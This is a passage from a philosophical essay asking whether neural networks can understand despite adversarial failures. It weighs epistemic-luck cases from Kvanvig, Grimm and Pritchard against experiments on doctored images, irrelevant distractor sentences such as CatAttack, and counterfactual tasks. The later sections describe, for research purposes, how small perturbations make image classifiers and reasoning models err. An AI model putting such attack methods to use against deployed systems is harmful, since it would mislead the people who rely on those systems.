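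Another common version covers only the belief the person actually holds. It requires that in every close situation where the driver would still think "That's a barn", there is a barn. The famous doctored panda does not violate this version, because the network labels that picture "gibbon", and only a wrong "panda" label would be a violation. The equivalent for the driver would be a real barn disguised as a church. To violate this version, an attacker would have to doctor a picture of something else until the network labelled it "panda", and that picture would normally be far from the panda photograph in pixel values.

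The formula above avoids this result by counting any false answer the method would produce. Epistemologists have a separate reason to prefer it, because a lucky guess that 207 + 86 = 293 would otherwise count as safe. The sum is the same in every possible situation.

### Kvanvig's lucky reader

Safety is a condition on knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to meet it too. Much of the debate goes back to an example in Jonathan Kvanvig's *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003). A woman reads a history book about the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything she learns from it is true, and she can answer any question about them from memory. But most books on the Comanche are full of mistakes, and she had no reason to pick this one over the others.

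Kvanvig concludes that she understands the Comanche dominance without knowing about it. Knowledge requires a non-accidental connection between mind and world, but understanding, on his view, requires only that her beliefs be true and that she see how they fit together, however she came by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later, more extreme version, in which the book is wrong throughout but the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks that this reader too could come to understand.

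Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, answers with an example about a blacksmith who performs a trick. He heats his anvil until the chestnuts on it explode, and swings his hammer so that it grazes each one just as it bursts. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself shatters the chestnut. Becky, a visitor, concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but on any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm says she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, just as the driver doesn't know she is looking at a barn.

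Grimm then divides cases like Kvanvig's by the quality of the source and of the surroundings. A source is good if it is more likely than not to be accurate about its subject, and the surroundings are good if most of the sources within easy reach are good.

| Source | Surroundings | Kvanvig's verdict | Grimm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Knowledge and understanding are both possible | The same |
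| Good | Bad | Only understanding is possible | Both are possible, depending on the details |
| Bad | Good or bad | Only understanding is possible | Neither is possible |

An example of a bad source is a writer who invents everything in his book about the Comanche and happens to be right each time. Grimm thinks a reader who worked out how the book's claims fit together would understand the logic of a story, but not the actual Comanche.

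In the middle row, Grimm borrows a case from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books gives the right answer. People who hear the story readily say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the capital. If knowledge is compatible with this sort of luck, Kvanvig's reader may have knowledge as well as understanding. But Grimm adds that we become less willing to credit her with either if she has just read and believed twenty worthless books on other subjects. He concludes that knowledge and understanding are present or absent together.

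The chestnut case fits awkwardly into this scheme. Becky's eyesight and common sense make her a good judge of hammer blows almost everywhere, so we could describe her as a good source in a bad place, like Hawthorne's lucky child. We could also say that her way of judging is bad in that shop, where it nearly always leads to mistakes. The same choice arises for a network under attack. If what matters is accuracy over its whole subject, as Grimm's definition suggests, rare adversarial inputs don't make the network a bad source. To conclude that it is a bad source, a critic has to judge it only on the inputs that attackers choose.

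### Pritchard's fire officers

Duncan Pritchard, who devised the example of the boy and the fire chief, takes a position between Kvanvig's and Grimm's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes two kinds of luck. *Intervening luck* comes between the belief and the fact. Someone sees a rock shaped like a sheep, concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and is right only because a real sheep is hidden behind the rock. With *environmental luck*, nothing goes wrong, but the surroundings could easily have led the person to a false belief, as with the driver who looks at a real barn. Pritchard thinks both kinds rule out knowledge.

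Pritchard's main example is another house fire. The owner asks a fire officer what caused it, and she correctly explains that the wiring was faulty. He doesn't know that nearly everyone else at the scene is an impostor in a fire officer's costume who would have told him something false. (*Reassessing lucky understanding* (2022) calls the owner Nero and blames a faulty breaker box.) Pritchard concludes that the owner understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why. If he had asked an impostor whose made-up story happened to be true, he would have neither understood nor known why. Pritchard reads Kvanvig's example the same way. A reader can gain understanding from the one reliable book on the shelf, even if finding it was luck, but not from a book of rumours that happen to be true.

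Freeborn cites Pritchard for the view that understanding must be free of environmental luck, but Pritchard explicitly says that understanding, unlike knowledge, is compatible with environmental luck. He excludes intervening luck instead. Pritchard's cases don't support a stability test like Freeborn's, though there may be other reasons to adopt one.

Pritchard explains this by arguing that understanding is an achievement, and that a success can be an achievement even if the person could easily have failed. He imagines an archer who picks a target and hits it through skill, unaware that a force field protects every other target on the range. Hitting the target is still her achievement, although she could easily have picked a protected one and failed.

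The question remains open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hills agrees with Pritchard about environmental luck, while Kareem Khalifa and John Greco share Grimm's view that understanding and knowledge are subject to essentially the same standards. Finnur Dellsén argues that understanding survives another kind of hostile surroundings. He thinks someone who has correctly grasped how a car engine works still understands it after receiving misleading evidence that her teacher was unreliable.

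### From impostors to adversarial inputs

If Pritchard is right, the mere availability of adversarial inputs doesn't remove understanding. Suppose a network labels a clean photograph of a panda correctly, by a process that gives it some understanding of what pandas look like. It doesn't lose that understanding just because someone nearby might have shown it a doctored photograph instead.

This argument covers only the network's successes. If the owner of the house had asked an impostor, he would have believed a false explanation, and none of Kvanvig, Grimm and Pritchard would say that he understood why his house burned down. Similarly, a network that calls a panda a gibbon has got that picture wrong. But the owner would be mistaken about only one fire, and he could still understand how faulty wiring causes fires in general.

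The cases also differ in timing. Kvanvig's reader and the owner of the house are lucky while they are learning, whereas a doctored photograph usually reaches a network after training. A closer counterpart to the reader and the owner would be a network whose engineers happened to choose the only correctly labelled set of training images from a collection in which saboteurs had mislabelled the rest. By Pritchard's reasoning, the engineers' luck does not diminish what the network learned.

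The driver's case is closer to that of a network that is given doctored pictures in use. But epistemologists deny only that she knows that *this* is a barn. Nobody thinks she stops understanding what a barn is while she is in the district. So even if environmental luck prevented the network from knowing what is in a particular picture, it wouldn't follow that the network had lost its general grasp of pandas.

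The painted fronts would fool anyone who saw them from the road, while the doctored panda fools the network and not us. A critic might object to the comparison on these grounds, and the difference may be a reason to doubt that the network has the general grasp in the first place. But the barn case does not support this objection, which relies on how easy the picture is for people.

The luck that Pritchard does exclude from understanding may be a bigger threat to networks. A classifier that labels an image "panda" whenever it detects bamboo would be right about most photographs of pandas, but only in the way that the person looking at the rock is right about the sheep. An adversarial input that exposed this reliance on bamboo would show that the classifier's ordinary successes had been lucky. An adversarial input would show much less if it left open how the classifier recognises ordinary pandas.

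### Three measures of closeness

Anyone who thinks that understanding requires safety then has to explain what "easily" means. We hardly notice this problem in the barn case, because the fronts look almost the same as the real barn, the driver was very likely to look at one, and nobody needed to take any trouble to put one in her way. With adversarial inputs, these three measures of closeness (similarity, probability and effort) give conflicting results.

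A doctored copy of a panda photograph might be at a distance of 0.23 from the original, like the nearest error in the earlier calculation about noise. A second later, when the panda had turned its head, the camera would have taken a different photograph. If the pixel values of that photograph typically differ from the original's by 0.1, it is about 39 units away, as far as the noise moved the picture in the earlier calculation.

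| Measure of closeness | Doctored copy | Photograph taken a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in pixel values | Very close (0.23) | Far away (39) |
| Probability of turning up by accident | Practically zero | High |
| Ease for someone who is trying | Easy with a computer and the right program | Easy |

If we measure distance by pixel values, the network's answer on the original photograph is unsafe at any radius of 0.23 or more. But by the same measure, a terrible network's answer can be safe. Suppose a second network labels this photograph correctly under every change of up to 1 unit, but mislabels every other picture of a panda. Its answer on this photograph would be safe at a radius of 1, even though it would have been wrong if the photographer had waited a second. So safety by this measure can't be what anyone means by saying that an answer could not easily have been wrong.

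If closeness is measured by probability, the doctored copy is instead a distant possibility. But epistemologists have a well-known reason not to equate the two. Someone with a ticket in a fair lottery of millions doesn't seem to know, before the draw, that she has lost, even though she almost certainly has. Pritchard explains this by saying that the situation in which she wins is very similar to the actual one, because only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently. A critic of networks can likewise argue that the doctored panda is close to the clean one, because only tiny differences in pixel values separate them.

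The comparison with the lottery isn't perfect. A draw will take place, and it will select somebody's ticket by the same process that could have selected hers. But ordinary processes in a camera are very unlikely to arrange thousands of tiny errors in the one pattern that fools a particular network, so someone normally has to produce that pattern deliberately.

The third measure takes this into account. Suppose a district has 10,000 real barns and one painted front, which a prankster drives ahead of our driver and sets up wherever he expects her to look. If she glances at a real barn just before he gets there, she could easily have been wrong, even though there is only one front. If the prankster leaves the front in his shed, it would be strange to deny that she knows a barn when she sees one. The number of fronts and their resemblance to barns are the same in both cases, which differ only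 in whether someone is trying to deceive her.

This seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by "easily", and it makes safety depend on who is around. The network's answer on a clean photograph is safe in a zoo where nobody wants to attack the network, but may be unsafe on a website under constant attack. That is a natural view of knowledge, which already depends on the surroundings in the barn case. It extends to understanding only if understanding requires safety, which Pritchard denies. Even on Grimm's view, adversarial inputs would threaten a network's understanding only in places where someone might use them.

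### Block's machine

These cases test whether understanding can exist without robustness. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that tests whether robustness could be enough for understanding. Its programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party replies sensibly throughout. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line in it. After each further line from the person, it finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and replies in the same way, until the hour is up.

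Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. The machine has that capacity for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Most people would probably say that the machine doesn't understand the conversation either.

Unlike LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, Block's machine has no missing entries. Its stored conversations cover every misspelling, irrelevant remark and string of odd characters that an examiner could type within the hour, so its worst-case error on those inputs is zero. It also has correct replies to what-if questions, such as what would have happened to the pressure of a gas had the volume shrunk to a quarter. A human expert who falls for one trick question has a worst-case error of 1. Judged by worst-case error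 alone, the machine therefore does better than any person who could make a mistake in an hour's conversation.

If Block is right about the machine, worst-case robustness isn't sufficient for understanding, though it could still be necessary. The example also weakens one reason for requiring it, which is that it would exclude systems that have merely memorised their answers. It excludes such systems only if some answers are missing, so a machine that has memorised every answer meets the requirement.

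A defender of an ability-based account can reply that the machine doesn't have the relevant abilities. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, for example, require what-if inferences, and retrieving a sentence isn't drawing an inference. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the account depend on how a system produces its answers, as model-based accounts do. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters has to accept that the machine understands.

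One could also object that the machine is impossible. If an hour's conversation contains 1,000 points at which there are just two sensible ways to continue, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. This doesn't rescue the claim that robustness is sufficient by definition, because a definition is supposed to hold in merely possible cases too. It does help the evidential claim. A real system that replied sensibly wherever a conversation went couldn't be using a complete table, since no table would be big enough. It would have to be generating its replies in some more economical way, and that is at least some evidence of understanding. (The economical way might still be a collection of shallow tricks.)

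### How ordinary people judge

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on intuitions about their cases. In *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018), Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested whether other people share them. They recruited American adults online, gave each a short story, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in the story knew or understood something.

The first experiment used Becky and the chestnut. In one version, the hammer nearly always arrives just after the chestnut has exploded from the heat, but this time the blacksmith swings a few milliseconds too early and the hammer shatters the chestnut. In another, the hammer shatters the chestnut as usual, but Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant and only hallucinates the scene, which by chance matches what is happening. Two other versions involved an ordinary true belief and a false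 belief.

The experimenters analysed answers from 154 people. The lucky timing made no significant difference to their ratings, which stayed high for both knowledge and understanding. In the hallucination story, both ratings dropped to around the middle of the scale, and they were lowest when Becky's belief was false. Another 46 people rated both her knowledge and her understanding in the two lucky stories, and again the two ratings hardly differed.

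Later experiments used Kvanvig's own examples. One of them, Swampman, comes from Richard Foley. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms its particles into a person who already has true beliefs about Mercury's orbit.

| Story | People | Source of the luck | Effect on ratings of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swampman explains Mercury's orbit | 80 | His beliefs arose by chance | Slightly lower |
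| Rebecca picks the one accurate book about the Comanche | 82 | The other books were wrong | No significant change |
| Rebecca reads a book that a hallucinating author wrote | 98 | The author was right by chance | Significantly lower |

None of the five experiments by Wilkenfeld and colleagues supported Kvanvig's claim that luck undermines knowledge more than it undermines understanding. The only difference they found in sensitivity to luck was in the opposite direction. The hallucinating author lowered participants' ratings of whether Rebecca understood the history of the Comanche dominance, but had no significant effect on their ratings of whether she knew it. Grimm was right that judgments of knowledge and understanding mostly vary together, but wrong about Becky, whom most participants credited with understanding.

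The pattern also resembles Pritchard's view of understanding, since people still attributed understanding in hostile surroundings but were much less willing to do so when the connection to the facts had broken. However, they treated knowledge in nearly the same way. An earlier study by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2012) also found that people attribute knowledge in cases like the fake barns, although some other studies have found more sensitivity to luck. If most people think that the driver knows she is looking at a barn, ordinary judgment supports the safety condition less than epistemologists tend to assume.

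The experiments were small. The first had about 19 people for each combination of story and question. With groups of that size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between "knows" and "understands" in any one story only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The experimenters excluded 132 participants from the first experiment, nearly half, for failing questions about the story, but including them didn't change the overall pattern. The experiments in which each person rated both knowledge and understanding were better at detecting a difference, and their results didn't show the one Kvanvig predicted.

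Results like these are evidence of how people use the word "understand", and they make it harder for a philosopher to claim that ordinary usage supports her view. They don't settle how we ought to use the word. None of the stories involved an adversarial input, either. Participants judged people who had got the right answer in risky surroundings, not someone who had failed a trick question. They also probably assumed that Becky understood hammers and chestnuts in general, whereas it is disputed whether a network has that kind of general understanding. Still, if people credit Becky with understanding when she would nearly always have been wrong, they are unlikely to withhold it from a system merely because a few rare inputs would have fooled it.

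Ordinary people demand more explanatory depth for understanding than for knowledge. In *Depth and deference*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2016) ran experiments with roughly 40 people per condition and found that participants were more likely to withhold "understands" than "knows" from someone who had little explanatory information. A person gains this kind of depth by learning more about why something happens, and being hard to trick doesn't add to it.

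Wilkenfeld and colleagues connect this demand with deference. On their view, we say that people understand a subject partly to mark them as worth listening to on the whole of it. If so, some robustness matters, because an adviser who was right once by luck may be wrong about the next question. How much robustness matters depends on what the next question is likely to be. A homeowner who consults an electrician wants good answers about her wiring, and has little reason to care whether a carefully worded riddle would confuse him.

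## Experiments that perturb what machines are shown

How much we can learn from an adversarial failure depends on how the system gets its ordinary answers right. Thought experiments can't settle that for a real network, but laboratory experiments can help. Most of them alter the presentation, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph or an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem, and check whether the answer stays the same. A few alter the target, so that the right answer changes, and check whether the system's answer changes with it.

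### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that classifiers hadn't learned the concepts behind their labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead attributed them to patterns that people can't see but that do indicate what is in a photograph. Networks learn to use these patterns because doing so improves their accuracy in training. A tiny change to the photograph can reverse the patterns, which lets attackers exploit them.

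A *feature*, in this work, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

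A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose every photograph of a cat scores 1 for the shape of the ears and 0.05 for a faint texture in the fur, while every photograph of a dog scores −1 and −0.05. Either feature alone identifies every animal. An attacker who can shift each score by up to 0.1 can turn a cat's texture score into a dog's, but can only lower its ear score to 0.9.

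To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as calling every cat a dog.
3. They altered each photograph very slightly, until the network from the first step gave it the new label.
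4. They trained a fresh network on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. They tested the fresh network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The altered photographs look almost unchanged to a person, so a cat labelled "dog" seems mislabelled. In the two-feature example, the photograph has a cat's ears and a dog's texture. A new network that learned from the ears would call ordinary cats dogs and get every test photograph wrong, while one that learned from the texture would get them all right.

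The table gives the accuracies on ordinary test photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

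Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, a network that relied on ears and other visible features would do even worse, since those features were consistently paired with the wrong label. The 43.7% must therefore come largely from patterns that the attack had reversed. This undermines the comparison with a Potemkin village, whose painted façades have nothing behind them, because these patterns were enough to classify many photographs the network had never seen.

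Ilyas and colleagues also explain why a picture that fools one network often fools others. They trained networks of five designs on the altered photographs. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks relied on similar patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, rebuilding the training photographs to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. A new network trained on these in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and resisted attacks much better than usual. But Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that little of the resistance survived an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Under that attack, a network trained on the rebuilt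 photographs classified only 2.0% of photographs correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial pictures. They conclude that the rebuilt photographs still contain non-robust features.

### Leakage, distillation and blind spots

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied to them. Gabriel Goh's objection was that visible features might leak into the training labels. Take the ear score again, with random labels, and suppose that the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label:

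| Animal | New label | Ear score | Score × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The last column averages 0.1, so a network could learn something about ears. But with the fixed rule, only the second and fourth rows remain, and their average is −0.9. Leakage may explain part of the 63.3%, but it can't explain the 43.7%.

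Eric Wallace suggested that the experiment was *distillation*, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another. The first network did learn from correct labels, and it determined how the experimenters altered the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the second network can have a different design, so it can't be copying the first one's weights. It can learn only features, and these must be useful for it to succeed on new photographs. This seems right, but it leaves open how heavily a normally trained network relies on such features, because the attack may well make them stronger than in ordinary photographs.

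Preetum Nakkiran raised a different problem. He made adversarial pictures that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and found that a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples don't use features of the data at all. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise.

Crawford and colleagues call these examples *adversarial bugs* and propose a way to detect them. They train four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and show them a photograph before and after the attack. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the attack has probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network. If the outputs change about as much as they would between ordinary photographs of the two classes, the attack has altered a feature that all the copies use.

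The two kinds of example also respond differently to routine image changes. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, as they had done with the training photographs. After these changes, 95.1% of the pictures from a standard attack kept their wrong label, compared with 3.9% of those built to fool only one network. The network labelled 85.7% of the latter correctly. The weakest attacks often found blind spots, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features. There is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of example.

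An attack that exploits a blind spot can make a generally accurate network fail. It exposes a flaw but reveals little about how the network usually succeeds. An attack on a shared feature is more informative because that feature also helps the network with ordinary pictures.

### Hidden patterns and artefacts

A useful feature may still not be a feature of the animals. Buckner connects this problem with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call something *grue* if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that favours properties like green, because tracking them helped our ancestors. An image network has no such evolutionary history, so it may generalise from patterns that seem as unnatural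 to us as grue. Buckner thinks that some of these patterns could still be useful to science.

He suggests that the patterns may be either real features that people can't perceive, like the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to flowers, or *artefacts* that the processing itself produces. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows that there was a bright light near the edge of the frame, but nothing in the scene had the flare's shape.

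Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots the signal beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, however many waves we add. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it misrepresents the signal's value there.

We therefore can't use accurate prediction to determine which features are real. Agreement between networks of different designs helps, because it makes a feature less likely to be an artefact of one design. But the five designs that Ilyas and colleagues compared were all deep networks and could share an artefact, just as different cameras can all produce lens flares.

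All recognition from photographs relies on symptoms, in the sense of Woodward's barometer, because every feature of a photograph is an effect of what was in front of the camera. Setting a barometer's dial by hand doesn't change the weather, and reversing the fur texture in a photograph of a cat doesn't turn the cat into a dog. Painting a dog's ears onto the photograph doesn't either. So the barometer comparison doesn't seem to show that a network relying on texture is any further from grasping a dependence relation than one relying on ears.

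The relevant relation is the photograph's dependence on the animal, the light and the camera. Someone who grasps it knows that a texture indicates a cat only if nobody has tampered with the texture, just as she would stop trusting a barometer after seeing someone nail down its needle. If the hidden patterns are real, the network may have found an excellent symptom of cats, but success on ordinary photographs doesn't show that it grasps when the symptom is unreliable. If the patterns are artefacts, the symptom also depends on the network's own processing, so interpreting it correctly requires knowing something about the network as well as about cats.

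Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes a similar middle position. He argues that networks develop inner structures that function partly like concepts, but that their failures in certain circumstances show they are only stand-ins. His title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his questioners. A network can resemble Hans by relying on clues that don't hold beyond its data. Boge is more concerned about networks that succeed by using patterns that do hold generally but for which no human has a concept.

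His reasons for withholding the word "concept" go beyond adversarial failures. He expects the owner of a concept to be able to combine it with others in new ways and to use it when what it refers to isn't present. He also expects concepts to be fairly stable, so adversarial failures count to some extent, but he doesn't require a concept to work on every possible input.

### The property that the network was tracking

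Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask whether a doctored picture makes the network err at all. They imagine StopSignDetector, a network that blinks a light when given a photograph of a stop sign. Its training shows only that it responds to some property S, perhaps too complicated for anyone to express, which most of the training pictures of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. A few pieces of coloured tape may remove S from a stop sign. If the light then fails to blink, the detector has responded correctly to the absence of S, and the result shows that it was tracking S rather than stop signs.

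If S is the target, the tape changes the target, and the detector is right to change its answer. The detector might respond perfectly to S without understanding anything about stop signs. Its failures would then show that it had learned the wrong dependence relation, even if it had learned it reliably.

Cappelen and Dever raise this point against people who want to treat outputs like the detector's as evidence about stop signs without giving them any meaning. They don't conclude that the output means S. On their own view, an output's meaning depends on factors outside the system, such as its training history, so the blinking light could mean "stop sign" and be wrong. But this doesn't make the detector understand stop signs. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could use "elm" to mean elms although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

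We also risk making mistakes impossible by definition. If we define S as whatever makes a system respond, its responses to S are always correct. In the same way, we could say that someone who bites into a wax apple was only ever tracking things that look like apples. We need evidence independent of the failure before we say that a network was tracking S.

Ilyas and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind, since the patterns their attack altered also helped a new network classify ordinary photographs. Adversarial bugs are different, because if a picture fools only one network, and flipping the picture usually restores the right answer, then any property S that the network was tracking would have to be a collection of unrelated accidents. It seems more accurate to say that the network has a blind spot than that it was tracking a strange property.

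Cappelen and Dever also argue that the overlap between S and stop signs in the training pictures gives us no reason to trust the detector on new pictures. This seems too strong, because networks regularly do well on test photographs they haven't seen. That gives us some reason to expect the overlap to continue in similar photographs, but none to expect it to continue after somebody puts tape on the signs.

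### How many images a network will call a cat

Cappelen and Dever ask which property a network responds to, while Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure how widely the inputs it accepts can vary. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they consider all possible images that a network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence and estimate the dimension of this set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary.

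To sample the set, they start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until the network is confident that it shows a cat. They repeat this many times from different noise. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the resulting images in the $j$-th independent direction, one measure of dimension is

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If variance is equal in 100 directions, $d$ is 100. If one direction has a variance of 99 and the other 99 have a variance of 1 each, $d$ is only about 4, because half the variance lies in a single direction.

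| Network | Numbers in each image | Dimension of the images it accepts | Dimension of natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |

A second method gives a smaller but still large gap for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It estimates that the images the network accepts have 500 or more dimensions, while natural photographs have about 20. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap *exponential misalignment*, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension allowed only two distinguishable values, 10 dimensions would allow 1,024 images, and 3,060 would allow about $10^{921}$.

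The proposed link with adversarial examples is geometrical. Suppose we pick one image at random, and centre the set of accepted images on another. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. Each direction in which the set has no extent therefore adds about 1/6 to the squared distance between the image and the set. With $D$ directions in total and a set of dimension $d$, these missing directions contribute

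$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For $D=3{,}072$, this is about 510 if the set has 10 dimensions, but only 2 if it has 3,060. (The full formula also has a term that depends on the set's size.) If the set has nearly $D$ dimensions, almost any picture is close to an image that the network would confidently call a cat.

This predicts that more robust networks accept sets of lower dimension, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. One network, which withstood attacks on about 71% of test photographs, had class sets of 140, 133 and 80 dimensions for horses, dogs and deer. People could recognise the images that the search produced for these three classes, but the images for most other classes and networks looked like noise.

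The study doesn't settle why adversarial examples exist, and Salvatore and colleagues say researchers still haven't agreed on an explanation. They doubt that non-robust features fully explain these examples, because robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept, rather than just ignoring a few patterns. Both explanations could be partly right.

One reason for caution about the measurements is that the comparison is uneven. The figure for the network covers everything it would accept, while the natural figure covers only actual photographs. People would also accept paintings of cats and images of cats overlaid with pixel noise, so the natural figure is probably too low as a measure of what people accept.

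The search also starts from random noise, which already varies in every dimension, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the final images are still mostly noise, and their measured dimension will be high. The dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easily small changes affect the network, which makes it less surprising that the dimension falls as robustness rises.

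Finally, Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with descriptions. They found a dimension of over 135,000 for both a description of a bedroom and a meaningless string of letters. A high dimension is therefore weak evidence about what concept a network has, since a string that expresses no concept gives the same result.

The noise images reveal a different failure from the doctored panda, because a network confidently reports a cat where there is none, rather than missing an animal that is there. If grasping what cats look like includes knowing what would not look like a cat, this is a failure about cats and not just about a particular photograph. But an ordinary network with this fault still gets nearly 95% of natural CIFAR-10 photographs right. Its answers depend on the animal as they should across the pictures people normally take, but not across a far larger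 number of images that hardly anyone would produce without searching for them.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

For a system that reads text, the closest equivalent of faint noise is a remark that makes no difference to the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems and found that the accuracy of language models dropped sharply. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. Since that instruction contains no mathematics, the models could already do some of the calculations they had been getting wrong. The added sentences therefore seem to have interfered with an ability the models had, rather than exposed a lack of it.

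Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, which introduced CatAttack. These *reasoning models* write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

A doubled error rate can still be low. A model that gets 2 problems in 100 wrong without the remark about cats and 4 in 100 wrong with it still solves 96, and a student with that record would plainly understand the mathematics. But the extra errors do show that the model's answers depend on something that shouldn't affect them. Some of the other additions are harder to interpret. One was a question about whether the answer might be around 175, which a reader could reasonably take as a hint. A model that follows the hint has relied on misleading information, which isn't quite the same as being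 distracted by an irrelevant remark.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey many other effects of presentation. Language models can change their answers when someone reorders the same information, rewords a question without changing its logic or mentions a misleading number early on. Song and colleagues suggest several causes. The training text contains human biases. Many models process each word using only the words before it, which makes them sensitive to order. Human raters, whose judgments help train the models, may also reward biased answers.

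If these explanations are right, at least some of the failures come from general tendencies in how models read and answer questions, whatever the subject. Those failures wouldn't show that a model misunderstands gases or fractions in particular. The survey's evidence about irrelevant sentences comes from 2023 work by Shi and colleagues, and CatAttack tested models from early 2025 or before, so neither gives an error rate for models released in 2026.

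### Questions with a changed target

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) took tasks that language models did well and changed an assumption behind each one. For example, they asked for sums in base nine, where the digit 9 doesn't exist and one carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base nine, because 5 + 8 is thirteen, or one nine and four units, so one writes 4 and carries 1.

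GPT-4 and the other models tested did better than chance on many of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar versions. The experimenters also asked simpler questions to check that the models had followed the new assumption. This check matters because a model that overlooked the words "base nine" would have misread the question but might still understand addition.

A model that grasps how carrying depends on the base should be able to adapt when the base changes, whereas one that has mostly learned the patterns of ordinary sums lacks the knowledge it would need. Dependence accounts therefore treat these failures as more direct evidence against understanding than mistakes caused by a remark about cats. But the results don't show that the models understood nothing, since they answered many of the altered tasks correctly. The models tested also date from 2023, and much more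 capable ones have since replaced them.

It isn't always obvious whether an experimenter has changed the right answer or only the wording. Song and colleagues report that small changes of phrasing sharply reduced language models' scores on tests of whether they can work out what other people believe. One study they cite, by Tomer Ullman (2023), modifies a standard test in which someone sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman added a few words to make the bag transparent, so she can see the popcorn and the right answer changes. A model that still answered "chocolate" had missed how beliefs depend on what people can see, which is a different error from being confused by new wording.

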